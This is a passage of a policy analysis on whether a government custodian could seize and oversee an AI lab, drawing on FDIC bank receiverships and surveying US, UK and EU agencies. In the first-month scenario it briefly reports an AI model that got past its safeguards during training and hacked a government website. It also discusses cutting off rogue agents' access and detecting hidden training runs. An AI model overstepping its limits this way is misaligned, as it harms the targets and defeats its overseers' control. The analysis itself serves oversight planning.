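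The warning period can also disappear, since a bank that runs out of cash or whose managers have committed fraud may fail within days. The seizure of an AI lab would probably resemble these sudden failures, because no falling capital ratio would start a 90-day clock and advance notice would give people time to copy the weights.

#### Buyers

The FDIC sold all or part of 463 of the 489 failed banks to other institutions. It found no acceptable buyer for the other 26, so it paid the insured depositors and sold the banks' assets gradually.

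Buyers were scarce early in the crisis because nobody knew what the loans were worth, so the FDIC offered to share the losses. For example, if a buyer acquired $70 million of loans and collected only $50 million, the FDIC would pay 80% of the shortfall, or $16 million. It used these agreements in 304 sales. The FDIC estimated that they saved $42 billion compared with paying out depositors, but it did not compare them with other kinds of sale.

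A sale also limits how much the FDIC has to know about banking. Washington Mutual, with $307 billion in assets, is the largest bank to fail in the agency's history. A single buyer took over nearly all of it in September 2008, at no cost to the insurance fund. The FDIC's resolutions division had 259 employees that month, too few to run a bank that size.

A wind-down would rule out most buyers for a lab, since the likely bidders are other labs. The closest example in banking is the 2009 failure of two "bankers' banks", which provide services to other banks. Few institutions want to enter such a specialised business. The FDIC ran both temporarily, then sold one to another bankers' bank and closed the other after giving customers time to move their deposits. A custodian could also give a lab's customers time to switch, but moving a deposit is much simpler than replacing an AI model that a hospital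 has built into its systems.

#### Contractors on call

Contractors did much of the ordinary work of the 2008–2013 receiverships, including bookkeeping, collecting loan payments, managing buildings and valuing assets. They accounted for 60% of receivership expenses in 2008 and 32% by 2013, as the FDIC's own staff grew.

The contracts in place at the end of 2007 were too few and too small, and approving new ones took too long. The FDIC let lower-ranking managers approve spending and quickly trained new staff to oversee the contractors. In the previous crisis it had let one company both collect payments on loans and sell them, but it refused to do so again because it was hard to write a contract that gave the company the right incentives.

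A government agency needs some expertise of its own even to hire outside experts. In January 2026, auditors for the FDIC's inspector general questioned $4.6 million in charges on a computer-support contract because the FDIC had not kept the data to justify them. If an agency with decades of experience has trouble checking invoices for computer support, a new one would find it much harder to check a contractor's report on a lab's training runs.

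### Tenfold growth from 2008 to 2011

The table gives the number of banks the FDIC sold or paid out each year, along with their assets.

| Year | Banks | Assets |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 24 | $341 billion |
| 2009 | 139 | $196 billion |
| 2010 | 159 | $97 billion |
| 2011 | 92 | $35 billion |
| 2012 | 51 | $12 billion |
| 2013 | 24 | $6 billion |

The FDIC's Division of Resolutions and Receiverships was far too small when the crisis began. In June 2008 the FDIC raised the division's authorised staff from 227 to 339, and by September it had authorised 825, but fewer than a third of those posts were filled. The agency had to find people, train them and follow the federal hiring rules, and it eventually reviewed more than 25,000 applications.

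The division peaked at more than 2,100 employees in 2011, almost ten times its size at the end of 2007. The worst of the bank failures had passed by then, as the banks that failed in 2008 had about ten times the assets of those that failed in 2011.

More than 80% of the staff at the peak were temporary. After the previous crisis, the FDIC had spent years cutting permanent staff it no longer needed, which badly hurt morale, and it didn't want to repeat that. It opened temporary offices in California, Florida and Illinois, where many finance professionals were looking for work, and closed all three by April 2014.

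The FDIC's plan to move employees from across the agency to the resolutions division in an emergency also failed. The agency had trained them for the work, but most were supposed to come from bank supervision, and supervisors were busier than ever because so many banks were in trouble. A government that planned to borrow AI specialists from its other agencies could have the same problem, since a crisis serious enough to justify seizing a lab would keep those specialists busy too.

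Retired employees were more useful because they had done the work before and could start immediately. In 2005 the FDIC had made it easier to rehire them during a crisis, and more than 60 came back.

The FDIC was so short of staff that it fell behind in paying some receiverships' bills, and some assets may have lost value because too few people were looking after them. It still got through the crisis because it had a trained core who could supervise newcomers, and because the recession had put thousands of people with banking experience out of work. A custodian for an AI lab would have no trained core, and it would probably find fewer experienced people looking for work, since AI specialists would still have other offers unless every lab had stopped.

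### Borrowed knowledge of banking

If the FDIC sells a bank on the day it fails, the buyer supplies the knowledge of how to run it. If the FDIC has no buyer yet and sets up a bridge bank, it has to find that knowledge elsewhere in the meantime.

Besides the staff it retains, the FDIC relies on a chief executive whom its board picks to run the bridge bank from day to day, as Tim Mayopoulos did at Silicon Valley Bank. The bridge bank's own directors are the chief executive and senior FDIC officials, who approve the business plan. They keep the business simple, accepting deposits and making low-risk loans to regular customers, so there are fewer difficult decisions to make.

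The FDIC relied most heavily on failed banks' own systems and employees in 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic Bank failed. Staff in the two divisions had identified 15 major gaps in the agency's technology, such as systems that could not cope with a very large bank, but it had not fixed them by the time of the failures. Using the banks' systems and employees helped it work around some of the problems, according to the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Top Management and Performance Challenges Facing the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation* (2026).

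The arrangement was good enough for such short takeovers because employees had little reason to obstruct a sale that might save their jobs, and any FDIC official could tell whether customers were getting their money.

An AI lab's custodian would have to rely on the lab's own staff far more than a bank receiver relies on a bank's, and for much longer. It would need the lab's engineers to explain what a piece of code does and whether a planned training run would make a model more capable. Some of them would oppose the closure, and all of them would eventually lose their jobs because of it. The custodian could reduce this dependence by allowing only simple activities, as bridge banks do. It could keep existing models running for customers and forbid all new training, so that officials had fewer technical requests to judge. But they would still have to be able to tell when someone was breaking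 the ban.

### The staff losses of 2025

An agency can lose standing staff faster than it can train replacements. In 2025 the federal government offered its employees payments to leave, froze hiring, and then planned to let agencies hire only one person for every four who left. The FDIC shrank from more than 6,300 employees to just over 5,000 in a year.

The inspector general's report of March 2026 describes staff losses among the people who close banks. The Division of Resolutions and Receiverships lost 22% of its staff in 2025, and 28% of those who remained could retire in 2026. The Division of Complex Institution Supervision and Resolution lost more than 20%, with "significant losses" in its Resolution Readiness Branch. The number of legal, computing and contracting staff who help at a closing also fell.

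For every 100 people in the FDIC's resolutions division at the start of 2025, 78 were left a year later. If everyone who could retire in 2026 did so and the FDIC hired nobody, 56 would remain. This is the worst case, since many people keep working after they become eligible to retire. But those nearest retirement probably include most of the people who worked through the 2008 crisis, because the FDIC hired few permanent staff at the time.

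The losses added to older weaknesses. In December 2024 the inspector general found that the FDIC was insufficiently prepared for the failure of large regional banks. The agency had never assessed its overall readiness before the failures of 2023. It had no method for estimating what a bridge bank would cost, and its written procedures did not clearly define some of the main roles that people had filled that spring. The complex-institutions division had consistently employed fewer staff than its budget allowed.

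Contracting was no better. A June 2025 report found too few contractors lined up for a crisis, no prices agreed in advance and no team to handle emergency purchases.

The FDIC has weaker plans for types of failure it has never handled. In September 2023 its inspector general reported that the agency had not fully decided what individual staff would do if it took over a large financial company under Title II of Dodd-Frank, a power it had not yet used. By February 2026, 4 of the report's 17 recommendations were still open. If Congress gave an agency the power to seize AI labs, the Title II example suggests that the agency might still be working out its staff's duties more than a decade later.

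Several facts make the decline less worrying. The inspector general credited the FDIC with better coordination between its divisions during the 2025 fiscal year. Fewer banks are in trouble than in 2008, and the agency could rehire some of the retirees. The FDIC also said it would have enough examiners for all the full examinations the law requires.

The FDIC has, however, proposed fewer targeted reviews and fewer dedicated examiners at banks with $10 billion to $30 billion in assets. That would save money while those banks are healthy, but a closing team might know less about a bank that failed. A new examiner needs three years of training, so the FDIC could not quickly reverse the cut.

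An agency for AI labs would be even more exposed to cuts like these. Banks fail often enough for Congress to see why the FDIC needs its staff, and banks pay for most of that staff through insurance premiums. If officials waited ten years for an AI lab to close, cutting their jobs would look like an obvious way to save money. Congress could charge AI companies a similar fee, but the FDIC's staff losses in 2025 suggest that independent funding does not protect an agency from a government that wants fewer employees.

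### Executive-pay reviews at the FHFA

The FHFA has had much longer than the FDIC to learn the business of the firms it controls. Yet in September 2022, 14 years after it took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, its inspectors found that it had not worked out how many staff it needed for reviewing executive pay at the two firms.

One official handled 57 of the 65 pay requests that arrived between January 2021 and mid-April 2022, according to the FHFA Office of Inspector General's *FHFA Could Enhance the Efficiency of the Agency’s Oversight of Enterprise Executive* (2022). There was a backlog, and the official's superior acknowledged that the staff were overworked. Since 2019 the team had changed leaders twice, moved between parts of the agency three times and lost most of its members. The inspectors recommended that the FHFA find out whether it had enough staff for the work and make sure that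 it did, and the agency agreed.

The staff also lacked independent data on pay. They had to compare each proposed salary with what similar companies paid, but those figures came from consultants working for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In November 2021 the staff warned their superiors that they had to accept the figures "as fact" and that the two companies might be able to influence them. The FHFA hired its own consultant in July 2022.

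Pay is a small part of the FHFA's work, and the inspectors did not claim that the rest of the agency was equally short of people. But pay is one of the easier subjects for a custodian to check, because the sums are in dollars, other companies publish theirs, and many firms sell advice on it. An AI lab's custodian would have far more trouble finding an independent consultant to check what the staff said about a training run.

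## Whether any state body could oversee an AI lab

Overseeing an AI lab takes at least four different abilities, and a government body can have one without the others.

### Four abilities

Testing a finished model means giving it tasks, such as breaking into a computer network, and measuring how well it does them. The testers need access to the model, computers, and people who can design hard enough tasks, but they do not need to know how the lab built the model.

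Supervising development is harder than testing a finished model, because an official has to read the plan for a training run, follow the results and judge what the run will produce. A lab may have hundreds of experiments under way, and a small one can matter more than a large one if it leads to a better method.

Whoever operates a lab has to do its managers' job, which includes keeping tens of thousands of chips working, protecting the weights, serving customers and deciding who works on what.

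Anyone with legal authority can order a lab to stop work, but confirming that it has stopped is much harder. Officials have to know where all the lab's chips are and tell forbidden work from permitted work on each of them. Reinforcement learning makes it difficult to tell the two apart. A model in this kind of training spends much of its time writing answers for software to grade, so its chips do nearly the same work as chips that answer customers' questions. An inspector might not be able to detect the difference from electricity bills alone.

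### CAISSI

The obvious American candidate is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI, called CAISI until autumn 2026), a Commerce Department unit that tests advanced AI models.

The US center for AI safety has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). At the state salary of $250,000 assumed earlier, that would pay 40 people and leave nothing for computers. When Washington Mutual failed, the FDIC's resolutions division had more than six times that many people and did not have to run the bank.

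CAISSI has also had trouble keeping a director. The government hired one in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, although an official said the department had always meant his appointment to be temporary (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs CAISSI's parent institute, took over as acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by November.

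The centre has also stopped publishing its test reports, and in August members of Congress began asking why. In October CNA relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would answer to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

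Some people think this could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings to please the technology industry. A custodian would also have to worry about lawsuits. If the owners of a seized lab sued, the government would need evidence that the lab's models were dangerous, and a judge might doubt test results that had passed through the president's staff.

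CAISI has experience testing AI models. In 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But American companies give it access to unreleased models voluntarily, and it has no power to enter a lab, inspect a training run or stop one.

### Other American bodies

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. Its other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

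The group has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of too much regulation. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* adds that the group will consider whether the law should require labs to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards. Such a requirement would help a custodian by creating a record of past incidents. The group coordinates other agencies and would have to borrow their engineers to test or supervise anything. Representative Lori Trahan objected that the group lacked a lasting strategy with authority from Congress.

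The US Tech Force could supply some engineers. The Office of Personnel Management announced it in December 2025, with a plan to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, for two-year jobs across the government. These recruits could help a custodian search records or count chips. But few people early in their careers have managed a large training run, and two years is barely long enough to learn how to supervise one. Technology companies, including AI developers, also support the program, so some recruits may hope to work for the firms they would be inspecting.

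The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories are the strongest American candidates on technical grounds. They employ tens of thousands of people, and the largest have budgets of billions of dollars. Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, has more than 37,000 graphics chips of the general kind AI labs use. The department's weapons specialists have tested Anthropic's models for dangerous nuclear knowledge, which few people outside government could legally do. In 2025 OpenAI installed one of its models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, so staff there have some experience of guarding and running a leading model they didn't build.

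Contractors manage all but one of the laboratories, so those laboratories can pay more than the ordinary federal scale. But none of the laboratories trains models that compete with those of the leading AI companies or serves millions of paying customers, and none has authority over private firms.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign electronic intelligence and protects the government's classified networks, knows a great deal about how people steal files. It opened an AI Security Center in 2023. Its budget and staff numbers are secret. The agency could help a custodian protect weights and look for intruders, but it would need consent or a new law to work inside a private lab's systems. Many researchers would also dislike having an intelligence agency in their office, and some might resign.

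### Britain and the European Union

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the best-funded government body for testing advanced models. The government gave it £240 million in 2025, and its annual budget is about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

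The UK's AI Security Institute tests the most powerful models before their release and publishes some of its results. It reported that the best openly published models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A custodian could use this to estimate how long a seized model would stay ahead of what anyone can download.

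UK AISI is a research directorate within a government department, and no statute entitles it to enter a lab or demand a model. It depends on agreements with companies, including a research partnership with Google DeepMind. It got access by being helpful, and if its staff helped seize one company, others might withdraw that access.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the opposite strengths. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy officials. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the Commission demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test their models or appoint outside experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It cannot take over a lab, and an order to stop selling a model in Europe would not stop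 a company in California from training the next one.

The table gives a rough judgement of each body.

| Body | Testing a model | Supervising development | Operating a lab | Stopping work and confirming it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI | Yes, on a small budget | No | No | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | No | No | No | Could coordinate agencies |
| US Tech Force | Could lend junior staff | No | Could lend junior staff | Could lend junior staff |
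| Energy Department laboratories | Yes, especially on nuclear risks | Only of their own computing | Partly: they run large computers | Could cancel jobs and count chips |
| NSA | Probably, on hacking | No | No | Could look for stolen copies |
| UK AISI | Yes | Little | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, with legal powers | Can demand documents | No | Can order a model off the European market |

No state body can do all four, and none has both the technical staff and the legal power to supervise a lab's development work day to day. A custodian would have to combine people from several agencies who had never worked together.

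### A custodian's first month

Suppose Congress has passed a custody law and a custodian takes over an American lab that uses 100,000 chips, some owned and some rented from two cloud companies. The custodian must stop all training of more capable models but keep an existing model running for hospitals and a few other essential customers. It can borrow officials from any federal agency.

#### Stopping the training runs

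Staff from the Energy Department's laboratories would be the best people to send first. They regularly start and stop jobs on tens of thousands of chips, and they would know to look for the scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs.

Cancelling every job would take minutes, but it might also cut off customers such as hospitals. The officials would need the lab's engineers to tell them which jobs were training, which were safety tests and which served customers. Large training runs break down so often that labs write software to restart them automatically from the last saved version. An official who did not know about this software could cancel a run and find it going again within an hour.

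#### Withdrawing AI agents' access

The lab's AI agents reach its systems through accounts and digital keys. The NSA's defensive teams have the closest experience of cutting off this access, since cancelling an intruder's accounts and keys is a normal step after a break-in. Britain's October 2026 budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to incidents with rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), but the unit has no track record yet.

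A list of official keys might not show everything an agent can reach. The Straits Times mentions an OpenAI model that got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website. The lab's staff would also have to identify which agents were doing useful work. If an agent repairs faults in the hospital service at night, a person has to take over that job before the custodian cuts the agent off.

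#### Listing copies of the weights

The Energy Department's laboratories have weighed and recorded their plutonium for decades, and a shortfall is a sign that some may be missing. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original file in place, so this method would not detect it.

The NSA's experience is more relevant but discouraging. After Edward Snowden, a contractor, copied its secret documents in 2013, investigators could not establish exactly how many he had taken, even though the files were on the agency's own network. An AI lab might have legitimate copies of its models in backups, at both cloud companies and on the machines of researchers studying them. The security engineer from the earlier example would know where most of the copies were. The custodian could compare her list with the lab's records of large file transfers, but if she left out a copy and the records were incomplete,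 officials would probably not notice.

#### Keeping essential services running

The FDIC has the most experience serving a closed firm's customers, and it relies largely on the firm's own employees to do so. No government body has run a commercial AI service on the scale of an AI lab's. With some preparation, Los Alamos could probably keep a copy of a model running for a limited number of users, but in the first month the custodian would depend almost completely on the lab's service engineers.

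#### Checking the records

FDIC investigators know how to secure a firm's documents and look for signs of concealment. On the first day, they could copy the lab's experiment logs, messages and test results to storage that its staff could not alter. CAISI's testers could then repeat some of the safety tests and see whether the results matched.

Records from outside the lab would be especially valuable, because the lab's staff could not have edited them. For example, the cloud companies' bills might show 8,000 chips in use during a week when the experiment logs account for only 5,000. There could be an innocent reason, such as a broken logging system, but the custodian would still have to ask someone at the lab what the other 3,000 were doing, and it would need its own engineer to judge the answer.

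### Whether lack of expertise rules out custody

All this supports an argument against custody. A custodian is responsible for what happens at the firm, and officials who do not understand the work cannot be responsible for it. No state has enough officials who understand frontier AI development, so no state should take control of a lab.

#### Stopping takes less skill than running

One reply to this argument is that closing a lab is different from managing one. Governments often halt things they could not operate. In March 2019 the United States grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second fatal crash, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aircraft safety, needed another 20 months to decide that the repaired aircraft was safe to fly.

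Checking that airlines had obeyed was also easy, because nobody can fly a passenger jet in secret. A training run is easier to hide. The custodian in the example has left 30,000 chips running, say, to serve hospitals and other essential customers. Suppose some engineers secretly use 5% of these, or 1,500 chips, for training. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, then in 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they do

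1,500 × (4 × 10^14) × (2.6 × 10^6) ≈ 1.6 × 10^24 calculations

At that rate they would need more than six months to reach 10^25. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that special rules should apply only to companies that train models above that threshold, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. So the engineers could not secretly train a new leading model from scratch in the first month. But improving an existing model with reinforcement learning can take far less compute, and the custodian has left them a very good model to start from.

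The custodian could take a digital fingerprint of the model's file each day, a short code that changes if anyone alters any number in it. This would show that the hospitals' model was unchanged, but not whether someone was training a second copy on the next rack. To find that copy, an inspector would have to know what software was running on each chip and why.

Nuclear inspections show that a small team can confirm a halt at a known site. In July 2007, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency confirmed that North Korea had shut down its reactor at Yongbyon, then monitored it with seals and cameras. They did not need to be able to run the reactor. But in 2010 North Korea showed American visitors a uranium-enrichment plant so advanced that many experts concluded there must have been an earlier one that inspectors had never seen. The custodian of an AI lab could likewise watch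 the lab's own data centres closely and miss a team using chips rented under another company's name.

#### Borrowed experts

Another reply is that the state can borrow expertise when it needs it. The FDIC hires contractors, and a lab's custodian could hire consultants, professors or engineers from other labs.

American law makes it hard for a federal custodian to bring in outside experts. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, some nonprofit organisations and government-funded research centres, including the Energy Department's laboratories, but not from ordinary companies. Professors understand the methods, but few have managed a training run on tens of thousands of chips. Most people with that experience work at rival labs and own shares in them. If they became federal officials, a conflict-of-interest law would generally make it a crime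 for them to work on a matter that would affect the value of those shares, unless they got a waiver.

Retired engineers who had sold their shares would be better. There may be several dozen, and a custodian could find out in advance who was willing to help. They would know how a lab works in general, but for the first few weeks they would still have to ask this lab's staff where things were.

#### People with reasons to mislead

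The staff who answered these questions would have lost much of the value of their shares, and some would oppose the closure or expect to work for a rival.

Companies can mislead even a regulator with many expert employees. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the flight-control software involved in both 737 MAX crashes. The FAA had aircraft engineers, test pilots and decades of experience. An AI custodian would have fewer experts and less experience, and it would ask for help from people whose company it was closing.

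The custodian could reduce the risk by interviewing engineers separately, asking people in different teams the same question, and rewarding anyone who reported a hidden training run. The safety researchers it retained might be especially willing to report one. These are ordinary investigators' methods and do not require knowledge of machine learning. But they work badly if only two or three people understand a system and all of them want to protect it.

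#### What the argument leaves standing

The more the custodian leaves running, the more expertise it needs. If it cut the power to every data centre and cancelled every cloud contract, an electrician and a lawyer could confirm most of the halt, but hospitals that use the lab's services would lose them the same day. Each activity the custodian permits to avoid that kind of harm gives someone another place to hide forbidden work, so the custodian needs better inspectors.

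Lack of expertise is therefore a strong argument against a long custody that keeps many services running, but a weak one against a quick and nearly total shutdown. The argument also ignores that if the government stays out, the lab's managers remain in charge, and officials who rely on their reports know even less than a custodian who owns the records. If the government has good reason to distrust those managers, a poorly informed custodian might still be an improvement. But officials should hesitate to act if the danger is only a guess that they cannot check.

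### Proposals to build expertise

Several proposals would give governments or outside bodies more knowledge of AI labs. Most were written to make AI development safer, not to prepare for a takeover, but some would greatly help a custodian.

#### Outside assessors

In 2026 OpenAI proposed rules under which outside evaluators would examine advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that these evaluators could not block a model's release, and that the institutions needed to assess the models did not exist yet. Policymakers would have to do much of the work of creating them.

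Eight days after OpenAI published its plan, Anthropic published a stricter one, modeled on the FAA's approval of aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called on governments and industry to set standards for independent evaluators and to make sure those evaluators have funding and access to models. It would also require companies to share details of their security with a government agency on request. A custodian could use those details on its first day to start looking for copies of the weights.

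In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary promises. The promises include internal controls on models during training, a team to check that the controls work, and outside audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The administration has not explained how it will check that the companies keep them.

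If there were an established group of assessors, a custodian could hire from it at short notice, much as the FDIC has contractors on call. The assessors would have seen several labs and would know what normal records look like. But labs would probably pay them in ordinary times, and an assessor who had approved a lab's controls a month before the takeover would have a reason to defend that judgement.

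Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, would be more useful still. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with them. The blogger thezvi welcomed the commitment in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* but thought labs were giving evaluators less access than they had promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

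Even with limited access, an evaluator who had spent a year at a lab would know what its main systems were called, which teams ran them and whom to believe. A custody law could give evaluators full access automatically on the day of a takeover, but this might make labs more reluctant to let them in beforehand.

A lab's reports to regulators would help a custodian less than its internal messages and test results, so the custodian should read the internal material first. thezvi argued that a company could satisfy a reporting law without revealing much, and noted that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law and another that it treats as its real policy.

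#### An industry regulator like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private, nonprofit body that writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects them and fines them. Nearly all firms that sell securities to the public have to join and pay its fees. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA and approves its rules.

A similar body for AI could set its own salaries and hire faster than a federal agency. It might also have political support, since Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and, according to Hindustan Times, has mentioned the SEC's and the Federal Reserve's approaches to risk as models for AI.

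The small number of AI labs would be a problem for a regulator modeled on FINRA. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so no single one can control it. An AI version might have six, each paying a large share of its budget. If one of them threatened to resist an inspection, the regulator would need a government agency willing to back it up.

An industry regulator like FINRA would help a custodian mainly by providing standard records and inspectors who already knew the lab, two of the things that make bank receivership work. But FINRA does not take over failed brokerage firms. A separate body, the Securities Investor Protection Corporation, handles that through a court-appointed trustee. Congress would likewise have to give the job of custodian to someone else, who would borrow the regulator's inspectors.

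#### Special pay scales

The ordinary federal pay scale stops just short of $200,000 a year. Congress lets the FDIC and the SEC pay more, and it could do the same for CAISSI or a new agency.

If a special pay scale offered AI specialists $400,000 a year, a fifth of the $2 million a rival might pay a training specialist, the agency would attract mainly people who wanted to do public service or had already made their money. Hiring 100 of them would cost $40 million a year, less than half the cost of matching rivals' offers to 50 training specialists. The officials would also be available before a crisis, and their expertise would let the custodian pay fewer of the lab's staff to explain their work.

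The comparison depends on the agency keeping its officials. A specialist who had spent three years inspecting labs would be worth more to a lab than when she joined the agency. Congress could delay part of her pay until she had stayed several years, on terms similar to those PG&E offered at Diablo Canyon.

#### Limits on training inside a lab

Proposals that deal with a model's release come too late for a government that wants to stop the lab from building the model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models more slowly. In his second essay, at the end of November, he suggested laws that would cover training inside the company.

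Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists the main measures. Companies would have to assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and the government could block models it judged unsafe after independent tests. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and it would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further.

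These rules would give some agency regular practice in supervising development, which no state body has now. Officials would have to read training plans, decide whether a lab had met a threshold and sometimes refuse permission. They would build a record of each lab's runs, which a custodian could compare with what it found on the chips. The waiting period would also give the government about as much time to prepare a takeover as the FDIC has when a bank is running out of capital.

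Someone would still have to hire these officials, and Amodei's measures would be hard to enforce without them. He rejected a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", so he did not intend his proposals as preparation for closing labs. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further and ban AI that people cannot control. Enforcing their ban would mean checking every lab indefinitely to confirm that nobody was building such a system.

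Amodei also wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Officials could use a voluntary delay like this to practise confirming a halt. They would ask the company for its chip records, compare them with the cloud companies' bills and see whether they could prove that the training had not begun. The company could test them by secretly running a small training job for them to find.
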